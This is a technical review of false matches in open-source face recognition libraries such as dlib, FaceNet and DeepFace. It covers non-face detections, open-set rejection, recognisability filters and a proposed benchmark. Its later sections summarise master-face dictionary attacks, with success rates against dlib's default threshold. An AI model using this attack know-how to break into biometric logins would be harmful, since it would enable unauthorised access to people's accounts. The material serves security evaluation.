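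King was therefore right to tell the user to compare Euclidean distances. The user's comment isn't evidence of false matches, because two embeddings of equal length with a cosine of 0.9 are more than 0.6 apart only if that length is above 1.34, and the user didn't report any lengths. The comment does suggest that dlib's embeddings point in similar directions and that the calculation for an even spread doesn't apply to them.

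### What a theorem about classifiers adds

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of classifier assigns almost 100% confidence to one answer when an input is very unlike its training data. The theorem covers networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. FaceNet also uses ReLUs, but some versions contain normalisation layers that the theorem doesn't cover.

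A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions with flat sides. Within each region, every class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. If all the pixel values of an image x are multiplied by a growing number α, the resulting images αx lie on a straight line. A straight line can't return to a convex region after leaving it, so the line eventually stays in one region. From then on, the gap between the highest class score and the others grows linearly with α, unless there is an exact tie.

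The classifier turns its scores into confidences with the softmax function, which makes them add up to 100%. With two classes whose scores differ by 0.1α, the confidence in the leading class is 52% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 50 and 99.995% at α = 100.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to real images, because pixel values have a maximum. Their measurements show that the problem can still occur within the valid pixel range. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and it gave noise images an average confidence of 82.5%, compared with 94.9% for real test photographs. When they multiplied random noise by a large enough α and then forced the pixel values back into the valid range, 99.9% of the images received a confidence above 95%.

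This applies only partly to face matching. Softmax confidences must add up to 100%, so some class always gets a share, even for noise. Distances have no such constraint, and an embedding can be far from every template. In dlib, multiplying the pixels by α may even prevent matches. If the theorem's conditions hold for its network, the embedding generally keeps getting longer as α grows, so it moves away from every template and stops matching anyone. In FaceNet, the scaling to length 1 cancels this growth, and the embedding approaches a fixed point on the sphere, but the theorem doesn't establish whether a template lies near that point.

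Some evidence also suggests that cosine scores detect unfamiliar images better than ordinary classifier scores do. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, replaced the last layer of image classifiers with one that computes a cosine for each class, and rejected an image if its highest cosine was too low. This separated familiar from unfamiliar images more clearly but slightly reduced accuracy (from 81.0% to 78.5% for one network on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes). The experiments didn't involve faces. Networks such as ArcFace also have an extra layer before the cosine, and Techapanurak and colleagues found that this layer didn't help with rejection, so their result may not apply to the libraries.

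Training can give a network some ability to reject irrelevant images. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training set and trained the network to give every class the same confidence on them. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, and its error rate on real test images stayed at 8.87%. But its average confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs hardly changed, from 76.4% to 76.1%. A face network trained in a similar way might reject noise but still accept something the detector mistook for a face, because it probably looks a little like one.

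### Open-set recognition

A commenter on dlib's announcement asked whether the model could detect that a person wasn't in the database. King said yes, since half its job is to reject such matches. This is an advantage over a classifier that has to pick one of the enrolled names. But the model learned to reject matches from pairs of different people, and a login camera may also capture posters, coats and wallpaper.

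In open-set recognition, software has to reject objects like these as well as the faces of strangers. Günther, Cruz and colleagues, in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, distinguish two kinds of people to reject. "Known unknowns" appear in the training data but are of no interest, such as airport staff who regularly walk past a camera used to find wanted criminals. "Unknown unknowns" are people entirely new to the system. The distinction could also be useful for non-face images, since a developer could save a door camera's false detections and use them as known unknowns.

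To test this, the researchers enrolled 602 people from LFW with three photographs each and used thousands of other people in the collection as unknowns. They compared three ways of scoring VGG-Face embeddings. A threshold on cosine similarity, essentially DeepFace's default method, worked well when every probe showed an enrolled person but poorly when it also had to reject unknowns. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which was trained on the known unknowns, rejected them very well but not the unknown unknowns. The extreme value machine (EVM) handled both groups about equally well.

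For each enrolled image, the EVM looks at how close the nearest images of other people are. It then estimates the probability that a probe at cosine distance d belongs to the enrolled person:

Ψ = exp(−(d/λ)^κ)

The EVM fits λ and κ separately for each enrolled image, and λ is smaller when other people's images lie close by. If κ is 4 and a probe lies at a distance of 0.2, Ψ is 82% with λ = 0.3 but 4% with λ = 0.15. The EVM is therefore stricter for users with close neighbours, whereas a single threshold accepts the same distance for everyone.

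The competition on distant photographs of students also tested rejection of non-face images, because each recognition system had to label its own detector's mistakes as unknown. Two systems rejected almost all of these mistakes, even at loose thresholds. One used an EVM, and the other divided the detector's confidence c by the embedding distance d, so a crop with c = 0.3 scored a third as high as one with c = 0.9 at the same distance. Both had also learned a separate class for unknown people. A third system used normalised cosine scores and, as its threshold loosened, eventually gave every false detection an enrolled person's name. The systems used different detectors, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that matching software can reject most non-face images if its developers plan for them. The comparison function in face_recognition has none of these safeguards, since it receives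 only embeddings and a threshold.

Günther and colleagues nevertheless considered open-set face recognition far from solved. The system that correctly identified almost 90% of the known faces also made more than 30,000 false identifications, most of them presumably of real people who were not enrolled. Seven years later, *Watchlist Challenge* (2024), which reports on another round with a larger version of the same dataset, still described unknown faces and false detections as a significant unresolved problem. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) notes that the field has received little dedicated attention and has no standard test protocol.

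*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) goes beyond the best score by taking the person whose photograph matches the probe most closely and checking how that person's other enrolled photographs rank. If the probe shows that person, the others should rank high too, whereas a stranger may resemble only one of the photographs. This worked with several embedding networks, but it needs more than one photograph per user, and its success with strangers' faces doesn't guarantee that it will reject images without a face, such as wallpaper.

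### False detections on an always-on camera

Rare mistakes add up. Suppose, for illustration, that a door camera processes ten frames a second, day and night, and the detector reports a face where there is none in one frame out of 10,000. That makes 864,000 frames and about 86 false detections a day. The program compares each false detection with the templates of 100 employees.

| Chance that a false detection matches any of the 100 templates | Average time between false matches |
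|---|---|
| 1 in 230,000 (FaceNet, threshold 1.1, evenly spread embeddings) | 7 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12 days |
| 1 in 100 | 28 hours |

The false matches would come in bursts, because consecutive frames from a fixed camera are nearly identical. A coat on a hook may cause no trouble for months and then, when the light changes, produce a match in every frame for an hour. The live-video function in DeepFace starts its analysis only after it has found a face in five consecutive frames. This removes brief false detections, but not ones that last as long as the coat's.

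A login that runs the camera only when a user asks for access has far fewer chances to produce a false match. With 100 logins a day and three seconds of video for each, the same detector would make about one false detection every three days. The program would also compare each false detection with one template instead of 100. If each template is equally likely to match, the second row of the table corresponds to one false match in about 900 years. That figure assumes nobody is choosing what to show the camera.

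## Experiments with non-face images and unrecognisable faces

Someone who chooses what to show the camera can make a face detector report a face where people see only a pattern. McCoyd and Wagner (2016), in *Spoofing 2D Face Detection*, altered photographs of faces until they could no longer see a face but the detector still reported one. They used the Viola-Jones detector, an older method that compares the average brightness of neighbouring rectangles and returns only yes or no.

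The detector found faces in the researchers' first images only when it read the files directly. When they displayed the images on a tablet and filmed it with a webcam, it found none. They then made images that could survive blur and camera noise, which look like abstract dot art. The paper shows four of these from a single run. When they were filmed on the tablet, the detector reported a face 18%, 9%, 97% and 70% of the time. The researchers' simulation of the camera had predicted 100% for the images that scored 18% and 9%. The abstract mentions printed images, but the experiments in the paper used only the tablet. A version with a granite texture failed because the detector stopped finding the face while people could still see it. Only the two researchers judged whether a face was visible.

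McCoyd and Wagner fooled only the detector. They didn't run a recognition network, so it is unknown whether any of their images would match a user's template. They suggest that someone might start from a photograph of an authorised user, but leave this to future work. The detector they fooled comes from OpenCV, as does DeepFace's default detector, so some DeepFace programs may also report faces in such images. They didn't try the images on face_recognition's detectors, which are different.

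*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) had already presented similar images, which look like static or abstract patterns to people but which an object classifier labelled as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. That classifier had to pick one of its labels. The Viola-Jones detector can reject an image, and its training includes non-face images, but McCoyd and Wagner still fooled it. A reject option may prevent accidental errors, but it doesn't by itself stop an image built to get past it.

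### False detections that received a name

The two contests on distant photographs of students come closest to measuring how often a matcher gives a person's name to something that isn't a face. Few benchmarks count this error. According to Günther and colleagues, IJB-A, the newest face-recognition benchmark in 2017, included strangers but didn't penalise a system for matching a piece of background to a person.

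In the later contest, *Watchlist Challenge*, the systems searched 20,534 test photographs for 1,000 enrolled people. For their own baseline, the organisers used the MTCNN detector from facenet-pytorch, an open-source FaceNet package, and lowered its thresholds so that it wouldn't miss blurred faces. MagFace, a 100-layer network, then computed the embeddings. At the loosest matching threshold, the baseline made 25.63 false identifications per photograph, or about 526,000 in all. The test set contains only 25,856 faces of people who weren't enrolled, so about 500,000 of these identifications, or 95%, must have come from false detections.

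Nobody would run a system at that setting, and a stricter threshold removed most of the errors. The published results can be used to calculate an upper limit on how many false detections still matched. This limit assumes that every remaining false identification came from a false detection, although many probably came from strangers' faces.

| False identifications per photograph | Enrolled people's faces correctly identified | False detections that matched any of the 1,000 people |
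|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.9% | at most 1 in 24 |
| 0.1 | 62.3% | at most 1 in 240 |
| 0.01 | 31.4% | at most 1 in 2,400 |

Reducing false identifications from 25.63 per photograph to one lowered the share of correctly identified faces only from 73.6% to 70.9%. Most pieces of background evidently received low scores, which supports the view that an ordinary threshold does much of what a reject option would do. In a login that compares the probe with one template, the average chance of a false match would be roughly a thousand times lower than in the table, provided that a false detection seldom matches several people at once.

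The limits found with MagFace may not hold for other systems, such as dlib and FaceNet. The lowered detector thresholds also let through a great many regions that probably look nothing like a face. A stricter detector makes fewer mistakes, but the regions it wrongly accepts should look more like faces and may match more often.

Some of the false detections also contained faces. The organisers counted a box as false if it overlapped too little with every labelled face, so a box more than five times the size of a face's label counted as false even if it contained the face. In the 2017 contest, detections of faces that had not been labelled also counted as false, and Günther and colleagues used agreement between several detectors to add 3,885 faces to the test set.

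DaliFace, which its developers had trained on artificially distorted faces, was the best system in the later contest at rejecting false detections (pieces of background mistaken for faces). At its loosest threshold, it rejected 36% of them and gave the rest someone's name. It rejected only about 2% of strangers' faces at the same threshold.

### Whole photographs without detection

A developer who switches DeepFace's detector off sends the whole photograph to the network. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, measured how this affects false matches while studying software that protects photographs from face recognition. They compared every pair of 500 portraits twice, once with the usual detection, alignment and cropping and once with the whole photograph shrunk to the network's input size. They used thresholds that researchers in this field have copied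 from paper to paper since 2021 and that are supposed to give an FMR of 1%.

| Network | FMR with aligned crops | FMR with whole photographs |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 2.04% | 2.38% |
| IR152 | 1.41% | 2.32% |
| IRSE50 | 1.82% | 3.67% |
| MobileFace | 0.79% | 5.36% |

FaceNet's rate hardly changed, while MobileFace's rose almost sevenfold. The portraits had no identity labels, so a few pairs might have shown the same person. The researchers repeated the test with one photograph per named person, and the four rates ranged from 0.5% to 2.0% with aligned crops and from 1.5% to 8.9% with whole photographs.

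The whole-photograph test did not use the detector, so the extra false matches came from the matcher. All the images show faces, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a photograph without one would match. But Parlayıcı and colleagues attribute the extra matches to the background and framing that whole photographs of different people share, which move their embeddings closer together. This explanation is also relevant to non-face images. If an office enrols its staff with detection off, using a camera that always faces the same wall, every template contains some of that wall. So does every probe, including one taken when nobody is there. It is not known whether the wall alone would be enough for a match.

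### Ruined faces of different people match each other

A detector can also correctly detect a face that is too blurred, too dark or too covered for anyone to recognise. One might expect the embedding of such a face to move towards the boundary between that person and the people whose embeddings are closest as the image gets worse. Unrecognisable images of different people would then be scattered across the embedding space.

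In *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* (2021), Deng, Xiong and colleagues at Amazon found that the embeddings of unrecognisable faces cluster together. They took 10,000 faces from a training collection and damaged a tenth of them with blur, low resolution, rotation, distortion or something covering the face. An algorithm that groups nearby embeddings then produced one cluster of unrecognisable faces that was more than a hundred times larger than any other. They got the same result with naturally poor images that a detector had cropped from WIDER FACE, a collection for testing face detectors.

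The unrecognisable-identity cluster contains blurred, dark and covered faces together, so it isn't simply a group of images that look alike. Deng and colleagues write that in ordinary collections of object photographs, blurred images form one group and dark images another. They saw clusters similar to the unrecognisable-identity cluster in networks that recognise people by their whole bodies or match items of clothing. They suspect the difference from object photographs arises because telling faces apart depends on fine detail, but the paper doesn't test this explanation further.

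The distance between two images is better evidence that they would match than membership of the same cluster, because a grouping algorithm can link distant images through a chain of neighbours. Across ten training runs, two unrecognisable faces were typically about as close as two clear photographs of the same person. An unrecognisable face was about as far from a clear one, even of the same person, as clear photographs of two different people were from each other. In three collections, the average cosine distance within the cluster was between 0.32 and 0.43, which is below the cut-off of 0.687 that DeepFace's author chose for ArcFace, though that cut-off was for a different network.

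For a login, the consequences depend on the enrolled template:

- If the template comes from a clear photograph, a ruined probe usually fails to match, even when it shows the right person.
- If the template comes from a ruined photograph, ruined probes of other people may match it.

An intruder therefore gains little by showing a smeared picture to a system with clear templates. The system is more vulnerable at enrolment. If one employee in a search of 1,000 people enrolled with a dark photograph, the system could falsely match that employee with everyone who walks past the camera too quickly.

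These are failures of the matcher, because the detector correctly found faces in the images. It isn't clear whether images without faces fall in the same cluster. Deng and colleagues mention that their collections included some non-faces, but don't report how many there were or where their embeddings fell.

### Filtering by recognisability

Since ruined faces gather in one region, software can measure how close an image is to that region and refuse to decide if it is too close. Deng and colleagues define a recognizability score for an embedding f of length 1:

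e = 1 − ⟨f_UI, f⟩

Here f_UI is the average embedding of the unrecognisable faces, also scaled to length 1, and the angle brackets stand for the cosine between the two embeddings. An image at the centre of the cluster scores 0. The researchers cap the score at 1, and the software returns "unsure" if either image in a comparison scores below 0.60, meaning its cosine with the cluster's centre is above 0.40. A probe with a cosine of 0.7 scores 0.3, so the software returns "unsure" however close the probe is to the template.

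The filter was tested with an InsightFace embedding model on pairs of single images from IJB-C, a benchmark with many difficult photographs and video frames. Every "unsure" result was counted as a non-match.

| FMR | Genuine pairs missed without the filter | Genuine pairs missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17.5% | 11.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 45.4% | 18.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 69.8% | 38.2% |

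Although the filter turns matches into non-matches, it leaves fewer genuine pairs unmatched because it allows a looser threshold at the same FMR. Without the filter, many of the most similar pairs of different people are pairs of ruined faces. A threshold strict enough to keep these few pairs out also rejects many genuine pairs of good photographs.

This also explains why the filter did so little at an FMR of 1 in 1,000, where the threshold is already loose enough to accept most genuine pairs. Judging by dlib's LFW score, its default threshold is probably looser still, so a developer who adds the filter and keeps the default is unlikely to gain many more genuine matches. The filter could still stop a bad photograph from becoming a template.

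The gain also depends on the images. On YouTube Faces, a collection of video clips, Deng and colleagues kept every frame but gave those with higher scores more weight when averaging each clip. Accuracy rose only from 96.62% to 96.64%, since 99% of the frames scored above 0.8. A user sitting in front of a laptop in a lit room will mostly produce high-scoring images too.

The filter rarely rejects good photographs. In a preliminary check of about 400,000 portraits, most scored above 0.8 in every gender and ethnic group, and almost none fell below the cut-off of 0.60. The choice of quality measure matters. On IJB-C, SER-FIQ did almost as well, missing 20.2% of genuine pairs at an FMR of 1 in 100,000, whereas FaceQnet brought no improvement at any setting.

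The score needs no extra training, and the researchers could reuse one set of ruined faces to find the cluster's centre for several networks. They didn't test it on dlib or FaceNet. For dlib, a developer would first have to check that the cluster exists and then replace the cosine with a distance, because dlib's embeddings don't have length 1.

In *Watchlist Challenge*, software from the company DERMALOG checked whether anything covered the facial landmarks and discarded poor-quality faces before matching. At their loosest thresholds, DERMALOG's two systems made 0.81 and 0.85 false identifications per photograph, the fewest in the contest, but correctly identified only 79% of enrolled people's faces. AdaFace correctly identified the most, 92%, and made 1.45 false identifications per photograph.

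Filtering gives up on the worst images, and Chai, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation*, tried to rescue some of them. They worked with surveillance faces, typically 16 to 32 pixels across, and found that many of these lay close to the unrecognisable-identity cluster. Their recognizability index combines three cosine distances:

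ξ = d_UI · d_N / d_P

Here d_UI is the distance of a face's embedding from the centre of the cluster, d_P is its distance from the typical embedding of the right person, and d_N is its distance from the nearest wrong person. A tiny constant added to d_P prevents division by zero. A clear face might have distances of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.9, in that order, which gives an index of 3. A badly degraded face with distances of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7 gets about 0.26. The right person isn't known when the system is in use, so the researchers trained the network to predict the index from the image alone. They also trained it to push faces with a low index away from the cluster.

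The network of Chai and colleagues brought modest gains. On TinyFace, a collection of very small faces, it ranked the right person first in 73.1% of searches, compared with 71.4% for AdaFace trained on the same data. On SurvFace, a harder collection, it accepted 48.5% of genuine pairs at an FMR of 1 in 1,000, up from 40.1%. It still rejected more than half of the genuine pairs, which may be acceptable for searching surveillance footage but not for a login. A login system can ask the user to move closer and try again, so Deng and colleagues' approach of refusing to decide makes more sense for authentication.

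### Matches that people would reject

Several of these experiments rely on people to judge whether an image shows a face or whose face it is, but a matcher's results can differ from people's judgments even for clear photographs. In *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020) tested six commercial systems (Amazon Rekognition, Face++, FaceSoft, FaceX, Kairos and Microsoft) in the summer of 2019. They identify the systems by number instead of name in their results so that readers cannot rank the vendors.

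Morphing software altered photographs of 170 men and 132 women to make each person look like someone of the other sex or like a Black person. Each face-recognition system then compared the altered face with a different, unaltered photograph of the same person, at the threshold its vendor recommended. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each system declared a match.

| Change to one photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
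|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man made to look female | 100 | 93.5 | 100 | 98.8 | 42.9 | 99.4 |
| Woman made to look male | 99.2 | 88.6 | 98.5 | 91.7 | 30.3 | 97.0 |
| Man made to look Black | 76.4 | 19.4 | 55.8 | 31.1 | 0.5 | 31.8 |
| Woman made to look Black | 43.9 | 6.1 | 44.7 | 11.3 | 0 | 18.3 |

System 1 accepted the most altered faces and was also the most accurate on ordinary photographs. In four tests that Hancock and colleagues chose because people find them hard, it made six errors in 700 trials, while people were right only about 70% of the time. The systems that recognised the most genuine pairs in those tests also tended to accept the most altered faces, although six systems is a small sample for a correlation. System 5 looks like an exception, probably largely because it is strict, as it missed between 20% and 65% of the genuine pairs in the four ordinary tests.

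Kairos, which also estimates sex, still classified 41 of the 170 men as male after the software had altered their faces to look female. It classified 105 of the 132 women as male after the change of race, so the last row of the table reflects changes in both race and apparent sex.

It would be wrong to count these matches as false, because both images come from the same person and much of that person's face survives the change. Hancock and colleagues concede that a match is "not necessarily wrong". The experiment shows that a face can change enough for people to take it for someone else while the software still matches it. An onlooker's opinion that an image doesn't look like the user is therefore weak evidence that the software will reject it. The same caution applies to images that don't look like faces at all.

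### The state of the direct evidence

No systematic test of dlib or FaceNet on photographs without faces has been found. *Watchlist Challenge* reports how many false detections produced a match, but for other networks. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested a FaceNet model without a face detector, but on portraits.

The remaining evidence is anecdotal. Neither DeepFace's test with a black image nor the complaint about dlib's detector and anime faces shows whether such an image would match a person. Such reports can show that something is possible but not how often it happens, because people seldom post on forums about images that caused no trouble.

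The evidence therefore doesn't support claims that these libraries "match anything", or assurances that the threshold will always reject a non-face image. The counts from *Watchlist Challenge* make frequent accidental matches look unlikely at a strict threshold, at least for networks like MagFace, but they don't establish whether the same is true of a network from 2017 at a default threshold of 0.6.

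### A test that would settle it

The missing measurement would cost little, because the software is free and photographs without people are easy to collect. Testers would enrol 1,000 people, using one clear photograph of each, and compare all the templates with four kinds of probe.

| Probes | Detector | What the testers learn |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 photographs without people | on | How often the detector reports a face, and how often that region matches someone |
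| One face-sized crop from each of these photographs | off | How often a non-face image matches if the program skips detection |
| Photographs of 30,000 strangers | on | How often a stranger matches someone |
| A second photograph of each enrolled person | on | The FNMR at the same threshold |

The last two rows provide the rates for strangers and genuine users with which to compare the non-face results.

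The test photographs should include textures, furniture, animals, statues and drawings, with a separate result for each kind, because an average made up mostly of textures could hide a high false-detection rate for animals. Blurred and covered human faces need their own category. Two people should check every false detection before seeing its score, since a reflection or background poster may contain a real face. Frames from the same video don't count as separate photographs.

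For dlib, the obvious thresholds are 0.6, the default in face_recognition, and the stricter 0.54. If the testers also publish the distances, anyone can work out the match rate at another threshold. For FaceNet implementations, the testers need to set a threshold beforehand on photographs of other people, for example at an FMR of 1 in 1,000. *Watchlist Challenge* found that for some systems, a threshold chosen on one set of photographs produced a very different number of false identifications on another, so the testers should also report the FMR they actually get.

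The sample size is based on the rule of three. If none of the 30,000 crops matches any of the 1,000 people, the chance of such a crop matching at least one of them is below 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. Splitting the photographs evenly among five categories gives 6,000 crops per category, enough to put the limit for each at 1 in 2,000 if none of its crops matches.

The test's 30 million comparisons of crops with templates don't justify an upper limit of 1 in 10 million on the false-match rate, because many of them share a crop or a template, just as many of LFW's pairs share a photograph. For the same reason, Parlayıcı and colleagues treat their sample size as 500, the number of photographs, rather than 124,750, the number of pairs they form.

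The evidence is weaker with the detector on. If the detector reports a face in 1 of every 100 photographs, the 30,000 photographs yield about 300 false detections. If none of these match, the chance of a match per false detection is below 1 in 100, and lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 would take about 300,000 photographs. The chance of a match per photograph is still below 1 in 10,000, which is the more useful figure for most developers.

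If the crops almost never match even without a detector, the lack of a reject option matters little for accidental matches, and developers can focus on strangers' faces. If the crops match often but the photographs produce no false matches with the detector on, the documentation should warn against switching detection off in any system that opens a door. If false detections often match even with the detector on, an unattended camera needs a further check before it acts on a match, such as requiring the same person to match in several separate views.

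## Experiments with images made to match other people

Someone who deliberately makes an image to match other people may succeed, even if images without faces almost never match anyone by accident. A master face is a single face image that matches the templates of many people, so an attacker can use it without knowing anything about the account's owner. An attacker can also alter their appearance to match one chosen person, which usually requires a photograph of that person.

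### Master faces for dlib, FaceNet and SphereFace

Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, searched for master faces among computer-generated portraits of people who don't exist. The search favoured portraits that a recognition network matched with many people in LFW, using only the match results, not the network's internal workings. The researchers ran it separately for dlib, a FaceNet implementation and SphereFace, another recognition network.

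They tested a single master face per network, and then a set of nine in which each new face was made to match the people the earlier ones had not matched.

| Network | LFW accuracy | Threshold | People matched by one face | People matched by at least one of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dlib | 99.38% | distance of 0.6 | 21.6% | 63.9% |
| FaceNet | 99.05% | FMR of about 0.1% | 16.6% | 43.8% |
| SphereFace | 99.22% | FMR of about 0.1% | 17.6% | 44.2% |

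The researchers used 4,038 people to find the single faces, and the table shows how many of the other 1,711 people those faces matched. They made and tested the sets of nine on the same 5,749 people, which may exaggerate the sets' coverage. The exaggeration is probably small, because the single faces matched almost the same share of new people as of the original ones (21.6% against 22.4% for dlib).

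At a false match rate of 0.1%, nine ordinary faces would match at most about 0.9% of people. FaceNet's nine master faces matched almost 50 times as many. For dlib, the false match rate inferred from its LFW score is 1 in 160, so nine ordinary faces would match about 5% of people. Its master faces matched roughly 12 times as many.

Shmelkin and colleagues attribute dlib's higher coverage to its shorter embeddings, which have 128 numbers, compared with 512 for the other two networks. The thresholds may also explain part of the difference, because dlib's default threshold probably allows about six times as many false matches as the thresholds used for the others, which were set at an FMR of 0.1%.

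face_recognition uses the same default. If a login system used that default, accepted uploaded images and allowed nine attempts, an attacker with these nine images would get into more than half of the accounts of people like those in LFW.

### Why one face can match people who don't match each other

dlib can tell the people in LFW apart well and still match one face to a fifth of them, for a simple geometric reason.

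If the templates of 128 people each lie 0.5 from a point c, in directions at right angles to each other, then any two are √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 apart by Pythagoras' theorem. At a threshold of 0.6, none of these people match each other, so the FMR among them is zero, but an image whose embedding is c matches all 128. A low FMR between real people therefore doesn't limit how many of them a constructed image can match.

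dlib's embeddings seem to have some of this structure. Shmelkin and colleagues found nine points in its embedding space such that 91.6% of LFW's people lay within 0.6 of at least one. An attacker needs images, though, and the researchers couldn't turn these points into useful ones. They trained a network to draw a face for each point, but dlib's detector found a face in only two of the nine pictures, and the best picture matched about 2% of people. Searching among realistic portraits worked much better, but it still left a gap between 63.9% and 91.6%.

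Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021) propose in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* that master faces lie in dense regions of the embedding space, where many people's templates are close together. If templates were spread evenly over a sphere, every point would have about the same number of them within the threshold, so no face could match far more people than another.

Master faces lie in dense areas of the researchers' two-dimensional maps, but such maps distort distances. The way the faces changed with the data is better evidence. The photo collections contained more men than women, and all eight of the main master faces looked male. When the researchers searched using only the photos of women from one collection, they got female master faces.

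The ages of the faces also fit the hypothesis. Images made with some networks showed old men, and those made with another showed boys, although most people in the training photographs were adults between 21 and 60. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the networks were trained on too few children and old people to tell them apart well. According to a warning in face_recognition, dlib's model also mixes up children. Shmelkin and colleagues also got many older faces, and suggest this is because white men over 60 are common in LFW and vary less than younger white men.

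None of these experiments tests the hypothesis directly. A direct test would require retraining a network so that its embeddings spread out more evenly and then checking whether master faces match fewer people.

### Newer networks and other people

Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf repeated the search on MagFace and two versions of ElasticFace in *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022). At an FMR of about 0.1%, nine master faces matched 6.4% to 8.6% of the people in LFW, compared with 43.8% for FaceNet. The lower figures are still seven to ten times what nine ordinary faces would achieve. Like FaceNet, the newer networks use 512 numbers per embedding, so embedding length can't explain why they did so much better.

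The newer networks score 99.80% to 99.83% on LFW, against 99.05% for this FaceNet implementation. The networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs were therefore also more resistant to master faces. Training that separates people more clearly could plausibly improve both.

Friedlander and colleagues also ran the search using a sample of Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW) with roughly the ethnic make-up of the world's population. This time they tested the nine faces on people whose images were not used in the search. But they set looser thresholds, at which the FMR equals the FNMR, because some networks rejected too many genuine pairs at an FMR of 0.1%. SphereFace, for example, rejected about 30%.

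| Network | Approximate FMR | Expected for nine ordinary faces | Master faces, people used in the search | Master faces, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dlib | 4% | 31% | 84.2% | 84.8% |
| FaceNet | 4% | 31% | 72.6% | 70.0% |
| SphereFace | 4% | 31% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| MagFace | 0.4% | 3.5% | 22.6% | 14.7% |
| ElasticFace-Arc | 0.3% | 2.7% | 13.2% | 6.2% |
| ElasticFace-Cos | 0.3% | 2.7% | 14.9% | 6.9% |

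The third column is calculated from the FMR, assuming the comparisons are independent. At dlib's threshold, nine ordinary faces would already match nearly a third of people, so its 84.8% is less dramatic than it looks. Master faces for dlib, FaceNet and SphereFace worked about as well on new people as on those used in the search. For the two ElasticFace versions, coverage fell by half on new people, so their LFW figures, which come from the people used in the search, may also be too high.

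### Networks the attacker hasn't seen

In all these experiments, the attacker is assumed to be able to run the search on the target's own network. To test attacks without this access, Nguyen and colleagues tried master faces made for one network on several others. They counted an attack as successful if the master face matched a larger share of enrolled people than ordinary impostors did. The table gives the results for faces made with a single network and a single photo collection.

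| What the attacker's network shared with the target | Users from the attacker's photo collection | Users from another collection |
|---|---|---|
| Design and training data | 9 of 12 | 7 of 24 |
| Design only | 0 of 8 | 1 of 16 |
| Training data only | 6 of 16 | 3 of 32 |
| Neither | 2 of 24 | 1 of 48 |

Master faces seldom worked on a network trained on different data, even if it had the same design. The tests also used lenient thresholds. The researchers set each threshold where the false-match and false-non-match rates were equal, and for ArcFace on LFW this accepted 12% to 14% of ordinary impostors, far too many for a login.

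One of their targets was David Sandberg's FaceNet, which they had not used to make the master faces. On LFW, the most successful master face matched 1.5% of users, compared with 0.3% for ordinary impostors. On the IJB-A collection, the figures were 9.8% and 5.7%. These effects are much smaller than the 16.6% that Shmelkin and colleagues achieved with direct access to a FaceNet implementation, though the thresholds differ.

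According to *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026), Terhörst and colleagues argued in 2022 that several studies of master faces had tested networks that were already outdated, and that master faces did no better than zero-effort impostors against modern networks the attacker hadn't seen.

This is a strong objection to claims about face recognition in general, but it applies much less to dlib. Dlib's network dates from 2017, and anyone can download it. An attacker who knows or guesses that a login uses dlib can therefore run the search on the same network.

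### What 5 to 30 attempts achieve

Paik and colleagues studied an attacker who has no photograph of the user, doesn't know the threshold and sees only whether each attempt succeeds. The attacker knows which commercial face-comparison service the login uses and pays for access to it. The attacker uses the service's scores for pairs of public photographs to find crowded regions of its embedding space, then makes faces that fall in those regions. The access needed for Amazon's service cost about $100. The researchers didn't try the attack on any real login.

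At a threshold with an FMR of 1 in 10,000, they measured how many LFW photographs matched at least one of the submitted faces.

| Attempts | ElasticFace, ordinary faces | ElasticFace, master faces | Amazon, ordinary faces | Amazon, master faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.054% | 0.441% | 0.049% | 0.143% |
| 10 | 0.109% | 0.550% | 0.098% | 0.199% |
| 30 | 0.325% | 1.685% | 0.294% | 0.817% |

Master faces matched more photographs than ordinary faces in every row of the table, by a factor of two to eight. The paper's highlighted factor of 9.5 comes from a stricter threshold, with an FMR of 1 in 100,000 and five attempts on ElasticFace. It is based on very few matches, because the published percentages imply a test set of about 7,800 photographs, and the 0.076% that matched is about six photographs. A set of ten master faces matched only about four.

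The advantage is clearer at an FMR of 1 in 1,000, where 30 master faces matched 12.1% of the photographs and 30 ordinary faces matched 3.1%. Tightening the threshold to an FMR of 1 in 10,000 cut these figures to 1.7% and 0.3%. A stricter threshold therefore helps protect users against master faces too, but master faces still match more photographs than ordinary faces do. Neither of the studies that made master faces for dlib tested dlib on LFW at a distance threshold below 0.6.

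The risk to a single account remains small. With five attempts at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, master faces would fail on more than 99.5% of accounts, even with ElasticFace. The risk is higher for a door system that checks each face against many templates. With 100 people enrolled, five master faces would have about a 36% chance of opening the door, compared with about 5% for five ordinary faces.

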